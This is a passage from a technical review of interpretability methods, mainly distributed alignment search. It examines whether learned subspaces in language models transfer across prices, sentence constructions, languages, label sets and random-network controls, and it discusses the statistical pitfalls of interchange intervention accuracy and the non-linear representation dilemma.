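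Another problem is that the best IIA is the highest score over all layers and positions in each context. Wu and colleagues froze the subspace at each site but in effect chose the site again on the test prompts. Wu, Du and Pimentel note that several sites in Alpaca give good results for the same variable, so the best site could easily change between contexts.

Choosing the best site could inflate the results by a few hundredths. A score of about 0.53 on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.016. The best of 80 useless sites, each with a true score of 0.53 and independent errors, would score about 0.57 on average, so luck cannot account for 0.83. But the best of ten sites with a true IIA of 0.80 would score about 0.82. Choosing the best site could therefore hide a small loss in transfer, the kind one would look for in a table where every score is within 0.01 of the ceiling. Fixing the site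 in advance avoids the problem. Wu's published code does this for the left boundary, using layer 15 and token 80, but only on the original kind of prompt.

Reporting the average score over layers as well as the best layer's score would also help. For the answer to a multiple-choice question in Gemma 2, Mueller and colleagues found that replacing the entire activation vector scored 100% at its best layer and DAS scored 97%. Averaged over layers, replacing the entire vector scored 61% and DAS scored 95%.

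Wu and colleagues also ran each experiment with three random seeds and reported the best, reasoning that they were interested in the best attainable alignment and that gradient descent sometimes gets stuck before finding it. This makes sense for testing whether a good subspace exists, but less sense for testing transfer. Two seeds might score equally well in the training context but differ in the test context, which would be a sign that at least one is spurious. Choosing the seed using training-context data and then publishing the transfer accuracy of all three would reveal such a difference. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) warn more generally that unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in claims about a model's mechanisms.

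### Error bars for transfer accuracy

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an estimate of an average over a population. The researcher has to state which inputs and which interventions belong to the population, and can then attach a confidence interval to the score. If the number of pairs n is fixed in advance, the true average lies within

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, this is 0.043. If Wu and colleagues' context checks used 1,000 pairs, like their main tests, the score of 0.83 is compatible with anything from about 0.79 to 0.87. The fall from 0.86 may be nothing but noise, and the normalized score of 0.97 could be as low as 0.83 even if the floor and ceiling were exact.

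The formula no longer holds if the researcher checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value. The simplest version divides δ among all possible stopping points. This more than doubles the margin at 1,000 pairs, to 0.095.

A more efficient version imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a candidate value m for the true average. After n results B₁, B₂ and so on, the gambler has

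K = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − m))

where each stake λ depends only on earlier results. If m is correct, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore reject any m for which it does. These intervals shrink faster when the results vary little. For one compressed version of a digit-recognition network, with a fidelity of 0.99, Asiaee needed 64 tests to establish a fidelity of at least 0.90, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method. The saving would be smaller for an IIA of 0.83, because right-or-wrong results vary more at that level.

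Researchers looking for spurious subspaces will often want to choose their tests adaptively. Suppose 2% of source prompts have an amount within ten cents of the lower bound, and early failures make a researcher suspicious of this group. The researcher then draws 70% of sources as before and 30% only from the group, so the group makes up 31.4% of the new draws. If the subspace fails on every source in the group and works on all others, the plain average over these draws is 0.686, although the IIA in the original population is 0.98.

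Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by its original probability divided by its new one. The weight is about 0.064 for the suspicious sources and 1.43 for the rest, and 0.686 × 1.43 gives back 0.98. Still drawing a fixed share from the original population keeps the weights from becoming very large. The correction makes a deliberate search for failures legitimate, but in Asiaee's experiments plain random sampling needed fewer tests at the median, both to confirm high fidelity and to rule it out.

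The guarantee holds even if the intervention, including the source prompt, is chosen adaptively, but it assumes that base prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A researcher who sees a good result with one template and then writes a harder one has changed that distribution. It is safest to treat each context as a separate population and divide the permitted error probability among them. With 20 contexts and 1,000 pairs in each, the margin grows from 0.043 to 0.058.

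Separate scores for each of Alpaca's 20 irrelevant sentences would also be more informative than the average. An average IIA of 0.83 could arise if one sentence lowered IIA to 0.53 and the other 19 left it at about 0.85.

Even a very precise score depends on the choice of population. One of Asiaee's compressed networks had a fidelity of 0.98 when each test swapped about a tenth of its units, and 0.56 when each test swapped half. Asiaee also notes that the method estimates a score but does not attempt to identify the right causal structure. In the three-coordinate network, with enough pairs from context A, one could certify an IIA arbitrarily close to 1.0 for the spurious (c + d) direction.

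### How different were the contexts?

The Alpaca checks could probably detect some kinds of spurious fit. A subspace that tracked only the size of the amount would have failed on the new bracket, and subspaces that DAS fitted to a randomly initialized network fell to 0% on the same checks. But the contexts were otherwise very similar. Both brackets were 3 dollars wide, the irrelevant sentences left the instruction intact, and the True/False version changed only the two answer words.

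Every prompt named the lower bound first, so "above the lower bound" was always equivalent to "above the first number in the instruction". None of the checks could distinguish a subspace for one from a subspace for the other. Separating them requires a prompt that gives the bounds in a different order, such as "Say yes only if it costs at most 7.50 and at least 2.50 dollars".

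## Do subspaces carry over between sentence constructions, tasks and languages?

The checks on Alpaca changed a price bracket, added an irrelevant sentence or replaced two answer words. Researchers who study grammar in language models have tested subspaces across much larger changes. Linguists have long claimed that different-looking sentences, even in different languages, share an underlying structure. If a network represents that structure as one variable, a subspace learned on one kind of sentence should also work on the others.

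### From one English construction to another

In both "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", the thing eaten comes before the verb, and the usual place for an object, after "ate", is empty. Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler, the empty place a gap, and the link between them a filler–gap dependency. Many words can separate the filler from the gap, so a model that predicts the next word has to keep track of whether a filler still has no gap.

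Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, treated whether a sentence has a filler-gap dependency as a high-level causal variable with two values. Their prompts come in pairs, such as "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". A full stop can follow the first, but the second still needs an object, such as "him". They used DAS to learn one direction at each layer and word position in Pythia, a family of open models. Their main results come from the 1.4-billion-parameter version. They then froze each direction and tested it on seven constructions, including clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and relative clauses ("The boy who the man liked").

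Their measure is an odds score instead of IIA. For each pair, it is

log( (p_b / p_s) × (p′_s / p′_b) )

where p_b and p_s are the probabilities of the words that fit the base and the source before the swap, and p′ marks the same probabilities after it. Suppose "him" has a probability of 0.10 and the full stop 0.02. If the swap changes these to 0.05 and 0.10, the score is log(5 × 2) ≈ 2.3. If it changes them to 0.06 and 0.05, the score is still about 1.4, although "him" remains the likelier word. The odds score picks up partial effects, but it can show a good deal of transfer where no answer flips. Wu and colleagues made much the same complaint about the preference measure in the GPT-2 name task.

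Boguraev's group used two controls. The first was subject–verb agreement ("the boy is", "the boys are"), which also links distant words but involves no gap. The second used verbs with and without objects, where the candidate next words are again a full stop and "him", so a direction that encoded only whether a full stop was likely should do well on it. The frozen directions scored significantly higher on filler–gap constructions than on either control, at every position in one-clause sentences and at nearly every position in two-clause sentences.

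Transfer was far from complete, though. Scores fell when the filler changed from a person to a thing, even within the construction used for training. That difference plays no role in the usual account of these constructions, so the learned directions seem to encode something about the filler besides its presence.

Adding a clause also reduced transfer. Directions learned on one-clause sentences worked at the start of two-clause sentences, lost much of their effect at the first verb, and partly recovered by the second verb. The early success is weak evidence of transfer, because a left-to-right model receives the same kind of text up to the first verb in both cases.

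### Sources and sinks

Transfer between constructions was also asymmetric. Directions learned on common constructions tended to work on rarer ones, and transfer to pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was …") was especially strong. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model sees common constructions often enough to develop robust mechanisms for them, then reuses those mechanisms for rare constructions that resemble them. Relative clauses are an exception because they are the most common of the seven constructions but transfer little to the others. Topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked") is also an exception because it is rare but receives little transfer. The researchers note that both differ grammatically from most of the other constructions.

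Some of the asymmetry may come from the scaling. The researchers divide each direction's score by its score on the construction it was learned on. Suppose the best direction for construction A scores 6 on A and the best direction for B scores 3 on B, because A's prompts allow larger changes in probability. If each direction has half of the full effect on the other construction, A's direction scores 1.5 on B, a quarter of its own 6, and B's direction scores 3 on A, all of its own 3. A would then look like a sink, although the sharing is mutual. Dividing instead by the score of a direction relearned on the target construction would give 0.5 both ways.

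A more basic worry is that the directions overfit. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, argue that the change from people to things was not a strict test, since some of the output words stayed the same. They built test sentences that shared no vocabulary with the training sentences, and found that DAS results fluctuated significantly on them. Swapping the entire output of an attention head or MLP layer gave consistent results across vocabularies, partly because such swaps involve no training and so cannot overfit. However, they don't isolate a variable from everything else the component carries.

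Even so, Kumon and Yanaka's whole-component swaps support the main conclusion about filler–gap dependencies. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the same few middle-layer attention heads mattered across the seven constructions. But for words like "any", which need a suitable context such as a negation ("No student has liked any …"), the important components varied across eight such contexts, and the researchers found no single shared mechanism. So the evidence for a shared filler–gap variable comes from more than DAS, though a particular learned direction may capture that variable poorly.

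### When the model itself half-expects a gap

Taking an object out of one of two phrases joined by "and" leaves a gap that sounds acceptable in some sentences but not others. "I know what she looked down and saw" sounds fine, but "I know what she hates art and loves" does not. People rate many such sentences somewhere in between.

In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) learned directions on plain embedded questions such as "I saw what she got", froze them, and tested them on 33 of these joined phrases in GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B. For each phrase, they also measured how strongly the model links "what" to a later gap. They replaced "that" with "what" and added the resulting increase in an object's surprisal to the decrease in a gap's surprisal. The frozen directions had larger odds scores on phrases where this link was stronger.

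Low transfer is the right result for the unacceptable sentences. If a model doesn't predict a gap after "what she hates art and loves", then importing the filler variable from that sentence should not make it strongly predict one. Boguraev and Mahowald describe the ordinary filler–gap mechanism as present but blocked to varying degrees. From the transfer scores alone, a researcher might have concluded that the direction was bad.

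### From one language to another

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, asked the same question across 15 languages, from English and Italian to Farsi and Korean. They tested three variables: whether a subject is singular or plural, whether a person named earlier is male or female, and whether an embedded question has a filler. Only seven languages, all European, appear in the sets for all three variables.

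An English pair for the first variable is "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", followed by "is" or "are". The Italian pair is "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" and "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola", followed by "è" or "sono". In four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, the researchers learned one direction per layer and position in one language, then froze it and scored it on 100 pairs in another.

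Directions for all three variables transferred between languages. Transfer was significantly higher than in two controls. One kept the sentences but paired them with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", and the other tested each direction on the other two constructions. A direction for number in one language therefore worked better for number in another language than for gender or gaps.

Translation could explain some of this transfer. The sentence templates match across languages, so a direction might capture something like the difference between "man" and "men" and their translations. In reply, the researchers repeated the test for number and gaps with new output words, following Kumon and Yanaka, and transfer again mostly stayed above the controls. They also found that transfer falls as the languages' syntax becomes less similar, and argue that mere translations would not produce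 this pattern. This second reply is weaker because, by their own measurements, languages with similar syntax also tend to share more word fragments and more words of common origin, so a lexical effect could weaken in the same way.

Syntactic similarity between languages predicted transfer for every variable at every position tested. Language family was a less reliable predictor. For number and gender, transfer was significantly higher within families than between them only in some models and positions, and for filler–gap dependencies it did not differ.

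The researchers expected common languages to act as sources and rare ones as sinks, as with the English constructions. Instead, in mGPT, the only one of the four models with open training data, they found "hubs", languages that both give and receive a lot of transfer.

| Correlation across languages in mGPT | Number | Gender | Filler–gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer given and transfer received | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
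| Hub strength and similarity to the other languages | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hub strength and amount of training data | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The first row suggests that transfer is more mutual between languages than between English constructions. It doesn't show that any two languages transfer equally well in both directions, because a language could transfer well to one set of languages and receive transfer from a different set. The correlations are also based on 7 to 13 languages. With seven, a correlation of 0.44 is compatible with a true value from about −0.47 to 0.90.

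### From one set of answer words to another

Changing a task's labels is a smaller step than changing its language, but it shows where in a network a variable can carry over between contexts. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, gave models solved examples followed by a new case. In the main task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The examples could use the labels "true" and "false", or arbitrary labels with the same meanings, such as "cat" and "dog". They hypothesized that a model first infers the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the labels, then puts it into words.

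Tao and colleagues replaced the base prompt's activations at the last token with the source prompt's. Suppose the source prompt uses "true" and "false" and its answer is "true", while the base prompt uses "cat" and "dog" and its answer is "dog". If the two steps are separate and the swap falls between them, the model should output "cat", the source's answer in the base's vocabulary. A swap with no effect would leave "dog", and a swap that carried over the source's finished word would produce "true". Both count as failures, so a swap with no effect scores zero, unlike in the Price Tagging game.

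In Gemma 7B, swaps up to layer 17 mostly left the base's answer unchanged. At layers 18 to 20, they produced the predicted word at least 70% of the time with nearly all label sets. In later layers, they increasingly produced the source's own word instead. The pattern was similar in three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and in sentiment and topic classification. In the four-class topic task, the models sometimes produced a related word such as "science" instead of the assigned label.

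Tao and colleagues swapped the whole activation vector, so they had no learned subspace to freeze. Their closest equivalent was a set of probes trained on prompts with "true" and "false" and applied unchanged to prompts with other labels. The probes were accurate in layers 15 to 20 and fell to chance in the last eight layers. A probe doesn't show that the model uses what it detects, but these probes stop working at about the depth where the swaps begin to carry over the source's word. In the True/False check on Alpaca, agreement was also weakest near the output.

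### New entities, new templates and other attributes

Facts about the world pose a different problem, because a single name is associated with many of them. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. One test gives Llama 2 7B the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and sets the continent subspace to its value for Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". If the prompt is "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French" after the same swap. A subspace that carried everything about Tokyo would produce the right answer to the first prompt but not the second.

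The benchmark averages the success rates on these two kinds of test into one score. Huang's group learned each subspace on half of the data, froze it, and tested it on held-out data. One split tested new entities in the same prompt templates, and the other tested new templates with the same entities.

| What the swap replaced | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
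| DAS subspace | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS subspace also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A swap that did nothing would score about 50% on this test. The test uses prompts that the model answers correctly, so such a swap would almost always fail to change the target attribute and always leave the others intact. Ordinary DAS scores only about 7 points above that baseline. Its usual training rewards changing the target attribute but doesn't penalize changes to the others. In one case, swapping the continent subspace also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time.

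Adding the second requirement to the training loss helped more on new templates than on new entities. New wording may be the easier change, because the model still has to recall the same facts about the same cities. For the country of a city, subspaces from early layers failed on unseen cities. Success in changing the country was fairly high from layer 8 onward, and success in leaving other attributes alone rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Huang and colleagues report scores from the layer that did best on the test data, so these scores are probably a little too high.

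Some pairs of attributes, such as country and language or latitude and longitude, were hard to separate with any of the five supervised methods that the researchers tried. Requiring attributes to be separable may also be too strict in some cases. A city's country determines its continent, so moving Paris to Japan while keeping it in Europe would create a combination that no real city has. A subspace could represent the country exactly as the model uses it and still lose points for failing to produce that combination.

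MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, also tests frozen subspaces on held-out data, and DAS did best among the methods compared. The benchmark goes beyond the training data most clearly in the task of completing sentences with one of two names, where a private test set contains only unseen names and objects. For arithmetic, it phrases every pair of numbers in six ways, which makes it harder for a subspace to rely on one wording, but it doesn't reserve any wording for testing. Two of the tasks are multiple-choice, one about the colours of objects and the other about school science. MIB trains and tests within each task, rather than learning a subspace for the position of the right answer on the first and testing it on the second. Its high scores for answer position are therefore evidence only of generalization to new questions from the same task.

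### Subspaces that ought not to travel

Transfer can also show that a subspace is less specific than its label. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studied how models choose pronouns in short texts. One text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", before returning to the technician and stopping where the next pronoun belongs. A model could continue with "they" because the text pairs that pronoun with the technician, "she" because it is the most recent pronoun, or "he" because of a stereotype about technicians.

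The researchers learned a subspace for each of these three mechanisms with Boundless DAS, then froze them and measured the IIA of each on three data sets, each designed to isolate one mechanism. A subspace that matched its label should have the highest IIA of the three on its own data set. The recency subspace did so in all six models, with an IIA between 0.68 and 0.99. In Gemma 2 9B it showed the hoped-for pattern, scoring 0.99 there and at most 0.12 on the other two data sets. But in four models the recency subspace also had the highest IIA on the data set meant to isolate the pairing of technician and pronoun, and the subspace for that pairing did not have the highest IIA there in any model.

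Trinley and colleagues note that the pairing and stereotype subspaces tend to score high or low together, and conclude that they overlap. Similar scores are weak evidence for this. In three of the six models, the two subspaces come from different layers, so they can't share directions. They may still lie on a common pathway, as the researchers' separate analysis of attention heads suggests.

Other researchers assume that subspaces transfer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, used only questions without "not" to learn one subspace for the category of an answer, such as cities, and others for preferences within a category. They kept these subspaces fixed and found that adding "not" changes the preference but largely preserves the category. This interpretation assumes that the subspaces have the same meaning in negated questions, which comparing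 activations within them doesn't test.

### How far do different variables travel?

The scores from these studies can't be compared directly, because an odds score, a flip rate and RAVEL's average measure different things. Even so, the variables that transfer best do so from intermediate layers, after the model has computed what the input words imply and before it has selected an answer. Subspaces near the input fail on unseen cities, and representations near the output are tied to the answer words. A researcher who picks a layer only by its score in the training context could easily miss the intermediate layers.

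Transfer also depends on the kind of variable. Number, gender and the presence of a filler each have two values in these studies and a similar role in every sentence tested, and their subspaces carry over even between languages. The context that allows "any" seems to lack a common representation, although linguists have tried to give it a single definition. Subspaces for facts about cities carry over to new wordings, but intervening on them often changes other facts too. These results don't support ranking transfer by how different the contexts are, because an extra clause weakened transfer within a single English construction, while some transfer survived between languages with different scripts.

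### Can a variable be partly shared?

Most of these results are matters of degree, but they can be compatible with what sounds like a yes-or-no claim, that "the network uses this variable". Suppose a network uses one direction, g, to decide whether to expect a gap, and all constructions share g. In the training construction, a second direction e, at right angles to g, also changes with the filler, perhaps because it tracks the word "who". The network ignores e. Let the source and base differ by (2, 2) in the training context, where the coordinates are in the order g, e, and by (2, 0) in the test context.

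As in the earlier three-coordinate example, training that rewards a larger effect will favour a mixture, here a direction of about (0.92, 0.38). In the training context, swapping along this direction changes g by 2.41, more than the 2 from a swap along g itself. In the test context, it changes g by only 1.71, or 85% of the full effect. The network has one fully shared variable, but the measured transfer is partial because the learned direction is a mixture.

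Two separate variables can give the same number. If each construction has its own direction and the two are 22.5 degrees apart, swapping along one instead of the other also has 85% of the full effect. If g is −1 in the base and 1 in the source, and the output depends only on the sign of g, every swap with more than half of the full effect flips the answer and every swap with less leaves it unchanged. IIA would therefore not distinguish an 85% effect from a full one. The odds score measures the size of the effect but doesn't identify its cause.

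Training on several contexts at once can help separate these cases. Each construction would have its own e, so a direction that works for all of them should lie closer to g, and its score on a construction left out of training should approach that of a relearned direction. Boguraev and colleagues trained on six English constructions and tested on the seventh. Embedded questions and relative clauses received noticeably less transfer than the rest, which the researchers attribute to these constructions being common enough to have their own mechanisms. The sharing itself may therefore be partial in English. In the multilingual study, Boguraev and colleagues trained on one language at a time, so the decline with distance could reflect either less sharing or directions that are too specific to the training language.

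## Does the test expose fits to networks that have learned nothing?

Nobody knows in advance which variables a model like Alpaca uses, so it is hard to tell whether the result of a transfer test is correct. An untrained network avoids this problem because its weights are random, so it can't have learned a variable for any task. If a method finds a subspace with a high IIA in such a network, that is a false positive, and a good test should reject it.

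*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this kind of control with a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis picked out brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability methods can go wrong in a similar way. In the paper's demonstration, a simple probe on a language model with random weights predicts better than chance whether a film review is positive.

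The probe works on an untrained network because random weights scramble the information in a text without erasing it. A sufficiently powerful method can therefore recover that information, even though the network has not learned to use it.

### A random LLaMA

Wu and colleagues ran this control for the Price Tagging game. They gave random weights to LLaMA-7B, the model Alpaca is based on, and ran Boundless DAS on its first layer. The random model's accuracy on the task was near zero, yet the subspaces reached an IIA of up to 69%, depending on the token.

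A dummy that always gives the most frequent answer scores 66%. If the test used 1,000 pairs, the difference from this baseline is about two standard errors, which the best of several tokens could reach by luck. Wu and colleagues conclude that these subspaces push the model towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing them. They could also find subspaces that pushed it towards "dog" and "give".

The random model's IIA fell to 0% on all the robustness checks. This is no worse than chance, because the model's ordinary output is an arbitrary token, whereas a useless swap in Alpaca usually leaves a "Yes" or "No" in place, which is often right. The 0% score means that the push towards the right pair of words had disappeared. This was bound to happen in the True/False check, since a push towards "Yes" can't produce "True".

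The IIA also fell to 0% when they moved the subspace to a LLaMA with different random weights. That is weak evidence that the subspace was spurious, because a learned rotation is specific to one network's coordinates. Even a genuine variable would probably lie along different directions in a model trained from another random start.

Wu and colleagues say that their robustness checks "definitively clarify the situation", which seems too strong. Comparing 69% with 66% would have been enough to reject the subspace without changing the prompt, so the change of context could reveal little more. A harder test would start with a fit to an untrained network that looks excellent in the context where the fit was trained. Rotations rarely produce such a fit, but more flexible alignment maps do.

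### A map that fits anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the alignment map can be any invertible function instead of a rotation. They proved that some such map aligns any algorithm with any network, with an IIA of 100%, under five assumptions:

- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with all finite texts.
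- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the activations always identify the input.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
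- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The proof constructs the map as a kind of lookup table. In a layer with only two neurons, for example, the map can give the activations for each input number i the new coordinates (i, i), with the first coordinate standing for the variable. Swapping the first coordinate from input 2 into input 1 then gives (2, 1), which no input produces by itself.

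The last step of the swap is to convert (2, 1) back into activations. The map can send it to any activations that aren't already taken. Since the two coordinates identify both inputs, one can work out the algorithm's answer and choose activations that make the network give the same answer. Such activations are always available, because a small enough change to suitable activations doesn't change the network's answer, so each answer has a whole region of them.

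Suppose inputs 1 and 2 are the base and source from the first Price Tagging example. To support "left boundary", the map sends (2, 1) to activations for which Alpaca outputs "Yes". To support "bracket identity", another map sends (2, 1) to activations for which it outputs "No". Both algorithms can reach an IIA of 100% this way, although they predict opposite results for the same swap. A rotation doesn't allow this, because once the subspace is chosen, the two prompts' activations determine the activations that result from the swap.

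A new context wouldn't expose the lookup table. The table has an entry for every possible pair of inputs, including those in the test context, so its transfer accuracy would also be 100%. The test can work only because nobody can learn such a table from examples. Its entries are arbitrary, so seeing some doesn't help to predict the rest. Sutter and colleagues say that their theorem guarantees that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data.

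The researchers ran into this limit themselves. One of their algorithms for the task of comparing two pairs of objects only copies the first object and leaves the whole comparison to the output step. With 1,000 training examples, a flexible map fitted this algorithm to a trained network with an IIA above 99% on those same examples. With 1.28 million, the IIA reached at most 55%, even on the training set. They suggest that the map was too small to represent the very complicated function that the proof describes.

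### High accuracy on random networks

The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. When the base and the source are the same prompt, a swap changes nothing under any map, so an untrained network still gives its usual answer, even if it is wrong. But randomly drawn pairs rarely contain the same prompt twice, so a very high IIA is still possible in practice.

For their experiments, Sutter and colleagues needed a map that was flexible but still invertible. They used a reversible network, in which each layer splits a vector into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

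y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

where F and G are small learned networks. Subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ recovers x₂, and subtracting F(x₂) from y₁ then recovers x₁. This works however complicated F and G are, so one can make the map more flexible by enlarging them or adding layers.

With the most flexible map, the researchers reached an IIA above 80% on small random networks for the algorithm that computes whether the objects in each pair match. Guessing would score about 50%. The test inputs were held out from training, and because the objects are random lists of four numbers, practically every object in the test was new. Testing on new objects was therefore not enough to expose the fit.

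But the new objects were similar to the old ones. Each number lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the training data contain several million objects, so nearly every test object lies within 0.02 of a training object. A map that has learned to compare objects in this small space can therefore compare new ones too, without the network contributing to the comparison.

The researchers then used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the two-name task from the GPT-2 experiments, known as indirect object identification. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", swapping the name position should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

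Non-linear maps reached near-perfect IIA on random models of every size. The maps had a lot of freedom to fit, since Sutter and colleagues gave the variable half of all the coordinates and trained each map on a million swaps. The task was also easier than the one used with the random LLaMA. They counted only the two names as possible answers, so the model only had to rank one above the other, while the random LLaMA had to produce "Yes" or "No" from its whole vocabulary.

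Linear maps reached near-perfect IIA only on the fully trained model. In Pythia-410M, their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy, which began to improve around training step 3,000. The most flexible map scored near 100% at every step, including before training began.

### New names

In these experiments, no sentence appeared in both the training and test data, but the same names could. An appendix to the paper reports transfer accuracy when the researchers used one set of names for training and a different set for testing. They ran this test at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, halfway through the model.

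| Pythia-410M | Alignment map | IIA with shared names | IIA with new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Non-linear | Near-perfect | No alignment found |
| Fully trained | Non-linear | Near-perfect | Perfect |
| Fully trained | Linear | Close to perfect | Reasonably high |

This is a harder test than the random LLaMA provided. With shared names, the flexible map makes the random and trained models look equally good, but only the trained model passes when the names are new.

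The paper's main text states that the learned map fails to generalize when the names are disjoint, but doesn't mention that this happened only with the random model. A reader who skips the appendix could easily conclude that the maps for trained models fail too.

The likely explanation is that the map has to learn more of the task in a random model. GPT-2 Small has heads that copy whichever name the position signal indicates, and a trained Pythia probably has something similar. The map then only has to change the signal, and the model's own copying works for any name. A random model has no such mechanism, so the map must learn which activations favour "Juana" over "Kristi". Random weights give each name a vector unrelated to the others, so what the map learns about one name doesn't help with the next. This may also be why new objects were much easier than new names, since a new object had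 close neighbours in the training data.

The result comes from one model size, one layer and one task. Failing to find a map also doesn't prove that none exists, especially since these maps were hard to train. For a random Pythia-31M, the loss barely moved for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly dropped. The researchers also tried five more copies of Pythia-410M, trained from different random starts. One learned the task but was still hard to align with shared names, which they attribute to poor training of the map. Still, for poor training to explain the result, it would have to affect the random model with new names but not with shared ones.

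A more serious limitation is that a random network is a weak control, because it lacks both the variable and everything else that a language model learns, including that "Juana" and "Kristi" are both names. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls ruling out artefacts of this kind "a low bar" and lists controls that are closer to the trained network, such as randomizing only one block of layers or using a partly trained checkpoint.

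Pythia-410M at step 1,000 would be a good network to test. It has probably learned how common different words are, but it can't yet do the task, and the most flexible map already fits it almost perfectly with shared names. If that fit also failed on new names, this would be better evidence that the test detects when a network lacks the variable, not just when it has learned nothing.

### Linear or non-linear maps?

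Researchers who use ordinary DAS may not need to test on new names to reject most fits to random networks, because the restriction to rotations already excludes them. Sutter and colleagues cite exceptions from earlier studies, in which DAS scored above chance on random models. But a rotation is clearly much less able than a reversible network with many layers to fit an algorithm that the model doesn't implement.

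Rotations can also show where a variable is. In small networks trained to compare pairs of objects, the IIA of linear maps falls substantially in the third layer, perhaps because the network has combined the two comparisons into an answer by then. With non-linear maps, every layer looks equally good.

The argument against relying on rotations is that a network may store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. Linear maps may miss such a variable, while unrestricted maps can find variables that aren't there, and there is no agreed way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They say researchers never resolved the same debate about probes, where a more powerful classifier may learn a concept instead of detecting it.

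How much this matters depends on whether language models store variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites clear cases in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, but reports no known case of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Some apparent examples are weak. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a two-dimensional subspace can contain a circle. Rotations therefore seem a reasonable default for language models. Sutter and colleagues themselves recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features.

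Another solution might be to allow any map but trust only those that generalize to new contexts. Sutter and colleagues suggest that generalization should have a crucial role for this reason. However, in the trained Pythia, the non-linear map's higher score on new names is hard to interpret. The map may have found a part of the variable that the linear map missed, or it may have used the model's general knowledge of names to do some of the computation itself. Either would work on names that were not used to train the map, so the score doesn't show which happened.

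### Rival algorithms in one network

The control with new names separates a trained network from an untrained one. Researchers usually face a different question, which is what algorithm a trained network uses. Sutter and colleagues studied this with small networks whose algorithm they had chosen themselves. The task has three comparisons, A, B and C, each true or false, and there are two ways to compute the answer:

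(A and B) or (B and C)

B and (A or C)

The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables. The researchers trained one network so that particular neurons in its second layer had to carry "A and B" and "B and C", and another so that those neurons had to carry "B" and "A or C". They then froze each network and fitted both algorithms to it. The table gives the approximate IIA at the second layer.

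| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | The other | 0.75 | Almost 1.00 |
| B and (A or C) | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B and (A or C) | The other | 0.65 | 1.00 |

About half of the swaps should change the answer, so swaps with no effect would score around 0.50. Linear maps distinguish the right algorithm from the wrong one in both networks, although the wrong one still scores above this baseline. Non-linear maps fit both algorithms.

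All these scores come from test inputs drawn in the same way as the training inputs, so they don't show whether a change of context would expose the wrong algorithm. Testing on new objects alone might not expose it. A trained network has a general way of telling whether two objects match, so a flexible map could read A, B and C from its activations and recombine them into whichever variables the researcher asked for. That would work just as well for objects that weren't in the map's training data. The names experiment also didn't test whether a map learned on one sentence template works on another.

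Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can fit spurious features in trained models.

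## Can a spurious subspace pass the test?

As in the three-coordinate network, a new context exposes a spurious subspace only if it breaks the correlation that the subspace depends on, however different the prompts look. High transfer accuracy is therefore evidence only that the subspace doesn't depend on the correlations that the researcher broke.

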